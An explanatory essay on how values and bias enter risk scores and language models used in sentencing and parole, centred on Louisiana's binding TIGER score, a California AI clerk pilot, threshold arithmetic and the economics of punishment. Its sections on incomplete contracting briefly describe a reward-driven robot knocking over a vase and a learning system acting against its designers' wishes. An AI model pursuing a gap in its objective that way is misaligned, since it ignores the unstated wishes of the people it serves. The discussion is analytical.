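# Value specification and bias in AI systems used for sentencing and policy decisions

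## Which sentencing and policy decisions do AI systems already shape?

Courts, parole boards and government agencies use two kinds of computer system, risk scores and language models, when they decide whom to hold before trial, how long to keep someone in prison, whom to release early and who receives public money. A *risk score* is a number or band that estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, reconvicted or absent from court. A *language model* is a system trained on large amounts of text that answers instructions in words, and a court may use one to summarise a case or draft a ruling. Both kinds reflect somebody's view of what the decision is for. *Value specification* means choosing and expressing what a system should aim at and how it should weigh competing aims. *Bias* here mainly means a systematic tilt in the results for or against a group of people.

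The more authority a system has, the more harm a bad choice of aims can do. Louisiana has given an unusual amount of authority to a risk score called TIGER, which under a 2024 law determines whether thousands of prisoners may apply for parole.

### A rehabilitation tool that became a bar to parole

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University (LSU), and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who teaches there, developed it with the state corrections department using a $1.75 million federal grant. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency that funds state justice programmes, describes it as a tool for assessing prisoners' risks and needs as part of their return to society. Nordyke told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that examined the score with Verite News in April 2025, that prisons were supposed to give prisoners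 with the highest risk scores extensive addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), the university's own account of the project, reports that the developers fitted the TIGER score to 15 years of records on what happened to more than 100,000 people after Louisiana released them. It puts the score's accuracy at 80% or better, compared with 62% for the 13-question form the state used before. Parole officials began using the score in 2018, and at first it often helped prisoners. LSU law students cited low scores at hearings to argue for release.

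Under Louisiana's earlier statute, some prisoners could win parole with two votes from a three-member panel if they met several conditions, including a low-risk rating. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) abolished the two-vote route and made its conditions requirements for parole. From August 1, 2024, the panel must be unanimous, and the prisoner must have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence (previously 12), completed the required programmes, and received a low-risk rating from a validated instrument approved by the corrections secretary. The statute specifies neither TIGER nor a cut-off, so the department's choice of instrument determines which scores count as low risk. A companion law, summarised in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), ended parole for most offences committed on or after the same date, so the score requirement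 mainly affects people who were already in prison.

This makes TIGER a *binding score*, one that officials must follow by law. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

TIGER mostly counts facts about a prisoner's past: the crimes they committed, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions, and earlier parole revocations. It leaves out anything the prisoner has done in prison to reform. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk and Needs Assessment in the Criminal* (2015) calls factors that cannot change "static" and those that can "dynamic". A tool for planning treatment has good reason to consider both. Using a mostly static score as a test for parole has an odd effect in Louisiana, where the statute requires prisoners to take courses that do not change their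 scores.

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his September 2024 parole hearing, prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and Alexander had violated parole decades earlier, after a 1994 drug possession conviction, by drinking and staying out after curfew.

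ProPublica compared Alexander's case with that of Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar record but came before the board in 2021, when members could still disregard the score. A warden vouched for Allen, one member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. One good outcome does not prove that a score is inaccurate, since many people rated a moderate risk will never reoffend. Allen had a chance to argue that he was one of them, but Alexander did not.

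### How much of the fall in parole the score explains

Louisiana's corrections department told ProPublica that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them would otherwise qualify for parole. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports that the number of people paroled fell 78%, from 858 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 to 185 in his first two years.

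The score does not account for the whole drop in parole releases. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and a bar on eligibility could explain much of that fall. But the board also granted parole less often. By ProPublica's figures, the share of prisoners who won parole at their hearings fell from about half to just over a quarter under Landry. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases, some 158 more than the actual number. TIGER does not explain that gap well, because from August 2024 the prisoners who reached a hearing had already passed its test.

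The timing supports the same conclusion. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 71 grants of parole in 2024 and 114 in 2025. The 2024 total is about six a month, the same rate ProPublica reported for the first months after the rule took effect, compared with an average of 32 a month in 2023. Unless the two sets of figures count different things, parole grants had collapsed before the score became binding, and they recovered slightly in the first full year under the new rule.

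Other causes are easy to find. Landry appointed five of the board's seven members, and the two least inclined to grant parole voted for it in only about 21% of their cases, while the chair, whom his predecessor had appointed, did so nearly twice as often. A single vote against release now blocks it. The longer clean-record requirement removes people whatever their score. The board adds that a 2017 reform had widened eligibility and that the pool of people it helped has since run down, and that prisoners convicted of violent offences rose from about 43% of the population in 2012 to more than 55% in 2025. (LSU's account needs the same caution in the other direction. It credits TIGER with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter after 2017, when the reform was also at work.)

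Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoner's rating. This small figure is the firmest measure of the score's own effect, but it leaves out people who never applied because they knew they would be turned down, and their number could be much larger.

Many people whose TIGER scores bar them from parole will still leave prison early under a separate law that grants release for good behaviour without a parole hearing. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole has begun to review this group's risk and needs information to decide whether particular conditions of supervision would help them settle. This use is much closer to what TIGER's makers intended.

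The wider rollback of parole remains in force. The Crime and Justice Institute, a nonpartisan research organisation, has forecast that the rollback will double Louisiana's prison population by 2034 (cited in Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*).

Whether the rule is constitutional is an open question. The United States Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that tying parole to a score no prisoner can lower appears to do that, since the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. In a related case, Clarke reports in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Louisiana, held that a stricter voting rule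 for parole may be unlawful when a state applies it to earlier crimes. No lawsuit against the TIGER rule itself had come to light by early October 2026. An August 2026 class action, described in Law360's *Inmates Sue La. DOC Over Systemic Overdetention* (2026), makes a different claim, that the corrections department holds people past their release dates.

### Thresholds and errors

A score like TIGER predicts outcomes for groups. Experts told ProPublica that such a tool may correctly predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40. An invented example with round numbers shows what happens when the law still treats each person according to the score.

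Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court and 400 of them would be rearrested if released. The *base rate*, the share of a group for whom the predicted event occurs, is 40%. The court sets a *threshold*, a score above which it treats a person differently, for example by detaining them.

| | Would be rearrested | Would not be rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 300 | 100 (false positives) | 400 |
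| Below the threshold | 100 (false negatives) | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

A *false positive* is a person flagged as a future offender who would not have offended. A *false negative* is a person not flagged who goes on to offend. The score in this example is right about 800 of 1,000 people, the same 80% accuracy that LSU claims for TIGER. A quarter of the people the court detains would not have offended.

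If the threshold is lowered so that 520 people score above it, 360 of them would be rearrested and 160 would not. The number of future offenders the score misses falls from 100 to 40, but it flags 60 more harmless people. Its accuracy is still exactly 80%. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad it is to lock up someone harmless compared with releasing someone who offends. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment, knowingly or not.

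Accuracy also means little without the base rate. In this example, a rule that flagged nobody would be right 60% of the time, so the 62% accuracy that LSU reports for TIGER's predecessor would be barely better than having no tool.

Thresholds used in practice can be abrupt. The West Virginia Parole Board's *Regular Case Parole Guidelines* (2024) place a prisoner's total on the LS/CMI, a widely used risk questionnaire, in a band and assign points for that band. A total of 29 is "high" and earns three points, while 30 is "very high" and earns five, so a single answer on the questionnaire can add two points.

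The table assumes that rearrest is the event worth predicting. Every such system has an *objective*, the quantity its makers build or train it to maximize or minimize. For a risk score, this is usually the match between its predictions and some recorded outcome. That outcome is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want to know. A parole board wants to know whether a person will commit another crime, but LSU gives Louisiana's recidivism rate as the share of parolees who return to prison within five years. That measure misses the many crimes that never send anyone back to prison, and it can include people who were sent back for breaking a curfew.

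### Four degrees of authority

A prediction's influence on a decision depends on what an official may do with it. It has the least influence when the system only supplies *information*, which the official reads along with everything else. The Louisiana board's rules, in Justia's copy from September 2024, still describe the risk score as something the committee "will consider", along with factors such as the prisoner's plans for work and housing and participation in programmes. That is a fair description for a prisoner who has cleared the eligibility bar. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, said that during his time there he would not have thrown out a moderate-risk applicant and cared more about what the person had accomplished.

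The next degree is a *recommendation*, where the system proposes an outcome and the official can accept it or make a different decision, called an *override*. Two California courts are testing a tool that can work at this level or the previous one. Its maker, Learned Hand, combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what it calls an AI clerk for judges. In Riverside County, seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases have access, mainly for research, and the court says it does not use the tool for tentative rulings, as HSJ Chronicle's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports. In Los Angeles County, a pilot that began in February 2026 gave about six civil judges the tool to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Judges can still change a tentative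 ruling, so the tool's draft is effectively a recommendation.

The Los Angeles court describes the exercise as cautious. It told the news organisation CalMatters that testing currently uses motions that judges have already decided, and that any real adoption is months if not years away. But the contract, worth roughly $314,000, also allows tests on live cases and sets out a path for expanding into the criminal division, where the tool could work on motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that an error in a criminal case could deprive someone of their constitutional rights or wrongly free a guilty person.

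Judges at a court luncheon also raised the possibility of using the tool on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The court and the company deny planning this, though the court concedes that the contract would allow it. One judge who attended worried that colleagues would start from the tool's initial analysis and stick to it. The worry is reasonable, because if judges never override a recommendation, it effectively becomes the decision. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether this was happening, because both courts require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document.

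TIGER belongs to the third degree, the binding score, but only its unfavorable ratings are binding. A moderate rating denies a prisoner a hearing, while a low rating grants one at which the board may still refuse parole. For Alexander, this came very close to the fourth degree, a *full decision*, in which the system decides the case without an official's judgment. No court is publicly known to leave criminal sentences entirely to a machine. The closest examples are benefit and fraud systems that have acted against people with little human review.

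### Scores and language models

TIGER and Learned Hand's clerk are very different systems. Developers fit a risk score to past outcomes. *Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton et al., 2022) describes how federal researchers developed and validated PATTERN on records of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015. The Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN to sort prisoners into four risk levels and assign them to programmes. COMPAS, the commercial score at the centre of a long dispute over race, also estimates the chance of a new offence. Such a score gives a number for one narrow question. Its factors form a fixed list that critics can examine one by one if the agency publishes it, and its errors are wrong predictions, which can be counted a few years later.

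A language model can draft text on any question a court asks, using whatever documents the court supplies. There is no list of factors to inspect, and a well-written draft may be unfounded. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who collects cases of mistakes involving AI in court, has documented nearly 90 in state and federal courts in California since August 2024, according to CalMatters. Most of the cases in his collection involve lawyers or people representing themselves, but a US Senate inquiry also examined federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who had issued AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors.

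Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, concedes that his company's AI system may be biased but argues that one advantage it has over a human judge is that people can test it. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, though it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilot. Published results would be less conclusive than those for a risk score, which can be checked against whether released prisoners were rearrested. No later event shows in the same way that a ruling was correct, so someone has to decide what the right ruling would have been before anyone can test the system's draft for accuracy or fairness.

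## How are values written into a system that decides?

A person has to say what punishment is for before they can say what the right ruling would have been. Lawyers and philosophers usually give four answers. *Desert* is the idea that a punishment should fit the wrong the offender did. *Deterrence* means using punishment to discourage crime, by this offender or by others who hear about the sentence. *Incapacitation* means preventing crime by keeping a person locked up, and *rehabilitation* means changing the person so that they stop offending. Most legal systems pursue all four. US federal law, for example, requires judges to consider them all at sentencing and does not rank them.

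The aims often support the same sentence, but they conflict in the following two invented cases. In the first, a 61-year-old accountant stole $400,000 from a pension fund over several years. He has lost his licence, and nobody will trust him with other people's money again. In the second, police caught a 19-year-old with a drug addiction stealing a phone from a parked car, his fourth such theft.

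A judge who cared only about desert would give the accountant a much longer sentence, because he did far more harm and betrayed people who trusted him. A judge who cared only about incapacitation would give the young man the longer sentence, because he is very likely to offend again and the accountant is very unlikely to. Deterrence also counts against the accountant, because other accountants read the news and weigh their chances. Since this kind of fraud is hard to detect, a judge focused on deterrence might punish him more than he deserves. The same judge would see little point in a long sentence for the young man, an addict who doesn't plan ahead. Prison offers the accountant nothing he needs for rehabilitation, while the young man needs drug treatment.

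A risk score estimates only the chance of a new offence. That is most of what a judge needs to know when sentencing for incapacitation, but it is nearly irrelevant to what the defendant deserves. A state that brings risk scores into sentencing may therefore shift weight towards incapacitation without anyone having decided to. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, draw a similar distinction between pretrial detention and sentencing. Pretrial detention should depend mainly on whether the defendant will return to court and whether they endanger the public. A sentence also depends on culpability, remorse and society's sense of what the person deserves, so the same prediction is a much better guide to detention than to sentencing.

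The same aim can lead to very different uses of a score. Virginia adopted two, and the statistics required neither. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) recounts that the state's sentencing commission introduced an instrument in 1994 to divert 25% of the lowest-risk offenders to punishments other than prison. In 1999 the state developed another to identify the highest-risk offenders, and high-risk sex offenders could then face sentences up to three times as long.

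### The costs behind a threshold

A court that cared only about preventing crime would still have to decide how sure to be before detaining someone. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will offend if released. Let *a* be the cost of detaining a harmless person and *b* the cost of releasing someone who offends. If the court detains the defendant, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If it releases the defendant, the expected cost is *pb*. Detention is the cheaper choice when

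*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*

Adding *pa* to both sides gives *p*(*a* + *b*) > *a*, and so the court should detain when

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

| Cost of releasing someone who offends | Detain when *p* is above | Harmless people held for each future offender held, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *b* = *a* | 0.5 | 1 |
| *b* = 4*a* | 0.2 | 4 |
| *b* = 99*a* | 0.01 | 99 |

The last column shows what each choice means in practice. A court that detains people whose probability of offending is exactly 0.2 accepts holding four people who would not have offended to stop one who would. At a threshold of 0.01, it would detain almost anyone who came before it.

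Conversely, a threshold *t* implies that *b*/*a* is (1 − *t*)/*t*, so an agency that detains people above 40% is treating a wrongful release as 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful detention, even if nobody there has discussed the ratio. The invented court with 1,000 defendants could choose between a higher threshold, with 100 false positives and 100 false negatives, and a lower one, with 160 false positives and 40 false negatives. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the two thresholds are equally good. If *b* is 4*a*, the total harm is 500*a* at the higher threshold and 320*a* at the lower one.

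Criminal trials traditionally treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as an exact ratio, which he may not have intended, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Under the same formula, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. A court that convicts at 0.91 and detains before trial at 0.2 uses ratios that differ by a factor of 40. Some of that gap may be defensible because detention before trial is usually shorter than a prison sentence, but the law presumes that the detainee is innocent.

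The derivation assumes that detention does no harm to someone who would have offended. If detention instead does harm *a* to everyone detained, including future offenders, the court should detain only when *pb* > *a*, so the threshold becomes *a*/*b*. The threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25 when *b* is 4*a*, and from 0.5 to 1 when *b* equals *a*, in which case the court should detain nobody. People who agree on the values of *p*, *a* and *b* can still disagree about whether to count the harm to future offenders.

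Researchers can measure how many detained people lose their jobs, or how badly victims of crime suffer. They can't get *a* and *b* from data, because no measurement shows how much a harmless person's month in jail matters compared with a stranger's broken jaw. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe setting thresholds as a normative judgment, which the people who build the algorithm sometimes make alone, whether or not they have the right to.

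### Stating an objective

Designers can build value judgments into a system by writing down an objective, by training the system on past judgments, or by stating principles in words. They often combine these methods, but each tends to fail in a different way.

For the invented court, an explicit objective might be to choose the threshold that minimizes *a* times the false positives plus *b* times the false negatives. Designers usually add constraints, which are limits that apply regardless of the objective. If the jail has 400 places, the court can't use the lower threshold, which would detain 520 people, even when *b* is 4*a*. Other constraints restrict what information the system may use. Osoba and colleagues note that when researchers developed a score for federal parole in the 1970s, people considered it unfair to include characteristics a prisoner could not change, such as race, sex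 and age. Most of today's tools do use age, which is legal to use and predicts offending well.

Critics can read an explicit objective, which is a great advantage, but anything the designers left out has no effect on the system's decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the resulting distortion *omitted payoff bias*, where a "payoff" is anything the decision-maker cares about. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest, and one of them is the only carer for a young child. A judge may have good reason to release only the carer, but both defendants get the same score. Comparisons between judges and the algorithm are also misleading if researchers grade them only on rearrest, because a judge who accepted slightly more risk for the child's sake will look like a worse predictor.

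One partial remedy is to check a system against several outcomes. In earlier research on New York bail decisions, the two economists and their colleagues trained an algorithm to predict missed court dates, the risk that state law required judges to focus on. They found that it also outperformed the judges on rearrest, violence and racial disparities. That is reassuring for bail, but researchers can check only recorded outcomes, and there is no comparable record of whether a defendant's remorse was sincere or how much blame they deserved.

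*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that such omissions are normal and largely unavoidable. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every circumstance. People almost never write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and some facts are impossible to prove in court. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The *reward function*, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training, has gaps for much the same reasons.

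Incomplete contracts work because laws and customs fill in what they leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person who both earn rewards for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward function gives no points for vases. The person walks around it because she knows she could lose money, her reputation or her self-respect if she broke it. Lawyers call such unwritten but commonly understood duties *implied terms*.

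Sentencing laws are incomplete too, and judges fill many of the gaps. Officials can do the same for a risk score if they are allowed to override it, but not if it is binding. In Calvin Alexander's case, nobody had the power to make an exception for his age and disability, whether or not Louisiana's legislators would have wanted one.

The analogy is imperfect because much of contract theory concerns people who have their own interests and will exploit loopholes, whereas a fixed risk score has no interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference but argue that a learning system can still act against its designers' wishes whenever its reward function differs from what they want.

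Their discussion of measurement applies more directly to sentencing. Economists have shown that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than by their pupils' test scores, because teachers paid by results neglect things that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. A state that judged its parole board only by how many released prisoners returned would likewise give members a reason to ignore the injustice of holding someone who had reformed. At the extreme, an objective that counts only new crimes favours releasing nobody. The state might get better decisions by attaching weaker incentives to the aim it can measure.

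### Learning from past judgments

If designers can't write down everything judges care about, they can try to have a system learn it. They might train the system on thousands of past cases to predict the sentence a judge would give. Considerations such as remorse could then influence the result without anyone defining them, provided the case records contain some trace of them.

The system can also pick up influences that no judge would defend. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research that found Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after an upset loss by the LSU football team. Quirks like this tend to average out over many cases, especially if the training data contain no football results, but a bias that most judges share does not. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, as some of the bail research in the same review suggests, a system that imitates them will probably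 do so too.

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of how employers screen résumés, Cowgill (2020) argues that a system trained on human decisions can remove human bias only if those decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise it will preserve the bias or make it worse. Inconsistent decisions work a little like an experiment. If judges occasionally release the sort of defendant they usually detain, a system can learn from what those people went on to do that the judges were too harsh, but without such releases the records contain no outcomes to learn from.

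That remedy works only where later events show whether a decision was right, as they sometimes do for bail. Inconsistency alone can't correct a shared mistake about how much punishment people deserve.

Even unbiased decisions may be poor evidence of what judges value. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, point out that designers often train an algorithm to predict one thing while hoping to learn another. An algorithm built to replace a radiologist predicts the diagnosis a doctor makes in the moment, although its designers want the doctor's considered judgment. A judge hurrying through a long list of bail cases might also decide differently with time to think, but the court record contains only the hurried decision.

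### Stating principles in words

Language models make it possible to give a system values in the form that legislators use. A court could instruct a model to treat like cases alike, keep punishments proportionate and give weight to rehabilitation. Lawyers distinguish between a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A risk threshold is a rule, while a requirement that punishments be proportionate is a standard. A standard can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but whoever applies it must decide most of what it requires in each case.

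*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that the study of how judges should decide cases has the same basic structure as the attempt to make AI follow human values. People in both fields try to shape the future decisions of a powerful actor by specifying and interpreting language.

The typical failure of this approach is that the words don't settle conflicts between principles. If two men commit a burglary together and one of them looks after his disabled mother, a model told to treat like cases alike has a reason to give them the same sentence. If it is also told to consider each person's circumstances, it has a reason to give the carer a shorter one. Either answer is a fair reading of the instructions. The model's training will affect which one it gives, and so may the phrasing of the request, an effect researchers have begun to test.

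Winter, Hollman and Manheim (2023), in *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence*, examine this difficulty for future systems that match or surpass human judges. They divide the problem into *specification*, stating what a system should do, and *assurance*, being able to check and control what it does. Ross, Egler and Bastian (2023) summarise the argument in *Philosophical Dimensions of the Trial*, their introduction to the journal issue containing it. Scholars broadly agree on the values courts should serve, such as fair procedure, equal treatment and public trust. The legislature, the executive and public opinion should presumably have some influence as well. The literature lacks a specification precise enough to build from, and in particular an account of how a system should respond when these values conflict.

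Winter and his co-authors propose four means of assurance. *Verifiability* is the ability to assess how far a system's development and use match the values of the judiciary. *Transparency* and *interpretability* concern whether people can understand how the system operates and how it reaches a decision. *Interruptibility* is the ability to stop or alter unwanted behaviour.

TIGER does fairly well on interpretability but badly on interruptibility, because board members can't set aside an unfavourable rating. A language model that drafts rulings is less interpretable but more interruptible, since the judge can discard the draft. None of the four mechanisms can supply a missing specification.

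### Keeping the objective uncertain

More work on specification will help only if there is an answer to find. Osoba and colleagues criticise the common assumption that each application has one controlling value to discover. Even if such a value existed, they add, the people involved might not agree on it. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, goes further, arguing that high-stakes systems should not have a single fixed objective. He includes criminal risk assessment among these systems because it involves weighing the risk to society against the harm that prison does to defendants and their families.

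His argument starts from *impossibility theorems*, proofs that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy all of a set of principles that each seem right. Most of his examples come from population ethics, which compares possible futures with different numbers of people. The principles in these theorems together imply a cycle, in which each outcome must be better than the next and the last must be better than the first.

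An invented parole rule shows how easily a cycle can arise. A board has one place left on a release programme. If two prisoners' risks differ by more than five percentage points, the board prefers the one with the lower risk. Otherwise, it prefers the one who has served longer.

| Prisoner | Chance of reoffending | Years served |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 5 |
| Ben | 15% | 8 |
| Carl | 20% | 11 |

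The board prefers Ben to Ana because their risks are close and he has served longer. It prefers Carl to Ben for the same reason. But it prefers Ana to Carl because her risk is ten points lower, so the rule ranks someone else above whomever the board chooses.

Eckersley proposes letting the objective express uncertainty. One method is to leave some comparisons open, so that the system treats neither option as better. At least two of the comparisons have to stay open. If only one does, and Carl definitely ranks above Ben and Ben above Ana, then Carl must rank above Ana, which contradicts the third judgment.

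Another method is to attach a probability to each comparison. However the three prisoners truly rank, at least one of the board's three preferences must be mistaken. The probabilities of a mistake therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. Similarly, in a cycle of *n* + 1 comparisons, at least one must have a probability of a mistake of 1/(*n* + 1) or more. Eckersley argues that training a system on human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorems apply to any complete ranking, however the system acquired it. He suggests that a system could act when one option is more likely to be best by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

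The main objection to leaving comparisons open is that a court has to decide. Eckersley says the largest difficulty is knowing how to act in such cases. His options include doing nothing, choosing at random and asking for human supervision, and he admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing at a bail hearing leaves the defendant in jail, and choosing at random treats like cases differently. Asking for supervision passes the dilemma to a judge who has no better ranking than the system, although the judge can at least give reasons that the defendant can challenge on appeal. Eckersley's proposal therefore suits a system that gives recommendations much better than one that makes binding decisions.

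It is also unclear how widely the theorems apply. A bail decision rarely changes how many people will ever live, and the parole board could end its cycle by fixing an exchange rate, so that each extra year served offsets a certain amount of risk. Eckersley expects similar conflicts wherever objectives compete, and he cites impossibility results about fairness as early evidence. But he doesn't prove that sentencing must involve a cycle that no acceptable exchange rate can remove.

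### Taking values from law

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing values from scratch by taking them from law. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) treats the rewards given to AI systems as imperfect proxies for human goals and looks to legal standards as a better way to communicate those goals. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a trustee, who must act in another person's interest. This duty can be stated in one sentence, but courts have applied it to many different situations, and their rulings give a language model many examples of what it requires. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) explores using law to guide AI more broadly. Its co-authors include Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the comparison with incomplete contracts.

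The best argument for using law as the source of a system's values is its legitimacy. Elected legislators pass statutes, judges interpret them in public, and voters can press for changes. A list of principles written by a software company has none of these advantages. Law is an especially natural source for a system used in court, because the judge already has a duty to follow the law.

But law can be unjust. American law once enforced slavery and later racial segregation, and a system that took its values from the statutes of the time would have helped to enforce both. Louisiana's 2024 parole statute is a less extreme example. An elected legislature passed it, and a system that followed it would keep Alexander from getting a hearing, as his TIGER rating did.

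A defender of the proposal could answer that a system could learn from constitutions and general legal principles as well as statutes, since these also give people grounds for challenging an unjust law. This is a good answer, but someone still has to decide when a constitutional principle overrides a statute. In Louisiana, for example, the constitutional question about the parole rule is still open. A system that could settle that question would have far more authority than a parole board. If it had to wait for a court, it would keep applying the statute in the meantime.

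Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to consult human laws and customs, as the person carrying boxes does, but they consider building a community's particular norms into a system as impossible as writing a complete contract. Existing law also leaves many of the hardest choices open. A statute that allows detention of "dangerous" defendants gives no figure for *a* or *b*, so whoever sets the threshold must still decide how dangerous a defendant has to be to be detained.

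## Why does optimising a single measure of justice give extreme results?

*Optimising* means searching the available options for the one that scores best on some measure. Any single measure leaves out other things people care about, and the option with the best score often gives those things up completely. An agency can run into this problem if it hopes to avoid deciding how dangerous is too dangerous by choosing one goal that nobody objects to, such as preventing crime, and pursuing it as far as possible.

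### Detaining everyone and convicting no one

A court that tries only to minimise the number of offences people commit after release will release nobody. In the invented court with 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom would be rearrested, this prevents all 400 rearrests but also detains 600 people who would not have been rearrested. Ignoring the harm of detention sets *a* to zero in the threshold *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the threshold is also zero. Everyone has some chance of offending, so the court detains them all.

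A court that wanted only to avoid wrongful convictions would go to the other extreme and convict no one, because evidence never makes guilt completely certain and so every conviction carries some risk of a mistake. Here *b*, the weight given to letting a guilty person go, is zero, so the threshold is 1.

No legislature would adopt either rule, but a one-sided measure can still push decisions partway toward those extremes. For example, a parole board judged only by how many released prisoners return to prison would have a reason to release fewer people.

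### Rare and enormous penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. The question makes sense because enforcement costs money. Becker cites a federal estimate that crime and the fight against it cost the United States about $21 billion in 1965, almost 4% of national income, including more than $4 billion of public spending on police, courts and prisons. He looked for the policy that minimised the total loss from crime, enforcement and punishment. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that this approach implies an optimal amount of crime.

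Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Suppose an offence does harm worth 1,000, and the state wants potential offenders to face an expected penalty of the same size. For a *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about the average outcome, the expected penalty is the chance of capture multiplied by the fine.

| Chance of capture | Fine | Expected penalty | Offenders caught per 1,000 offences |
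|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Every row deters a risk-neutral person equally well. But catching 500 offenders takes far more police than catching one, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing extra. If the aim is to deter as cheaply as possible, each row is better than the one above it. There is no best policy, because the state can always save money by halving the chance of capture and doubling the fine.

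Becker's own model limits punishment by counting offenders' gains from crime as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974) questioned this in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, asking what evidence there was that society places any positive value on what a murderer or arsonist gets out of the crime. He proposed a different limit, *marginal deterrence*, which is the extra penalty that discourages someone from committing a worse crime instead of a lesser one. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, a person who has already committed an assault has nothing more to lose by killing the victim. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well take $5,000. Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, so they can't all be enormous.

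Later economists raised further objections. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the field that developed around these questions. Two standard objections concern risk aversion and limited wealth. Most people would rather lose 1,000 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing 100,000. Take someone who has 101,000 and places the same value on every doubling of their wealth. For them, a 1% chance of a 100,000 fine is as bad as a certain loss of about 4,555, while a 50% chance of a 2,000 fine is as bad as a certain loss of about 1,005. The rare, large fine therefore does much more harm than the frequent, smaller one to the people exposed to it, including anyone who might break the rule by accident.

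Limited wealth is a simpler problem. Someone who owns 10,000 can't pay a fine of 100,000. With a 1% chance of being caught, their expected loss is at most 100, a tenth of the harm they do. To raise the expected penalty to 1,000, the state has to catch at least one offender in ten. It could threaten prison instead, but prison is expensive, which defeats the purpose of saving money on enforcement.

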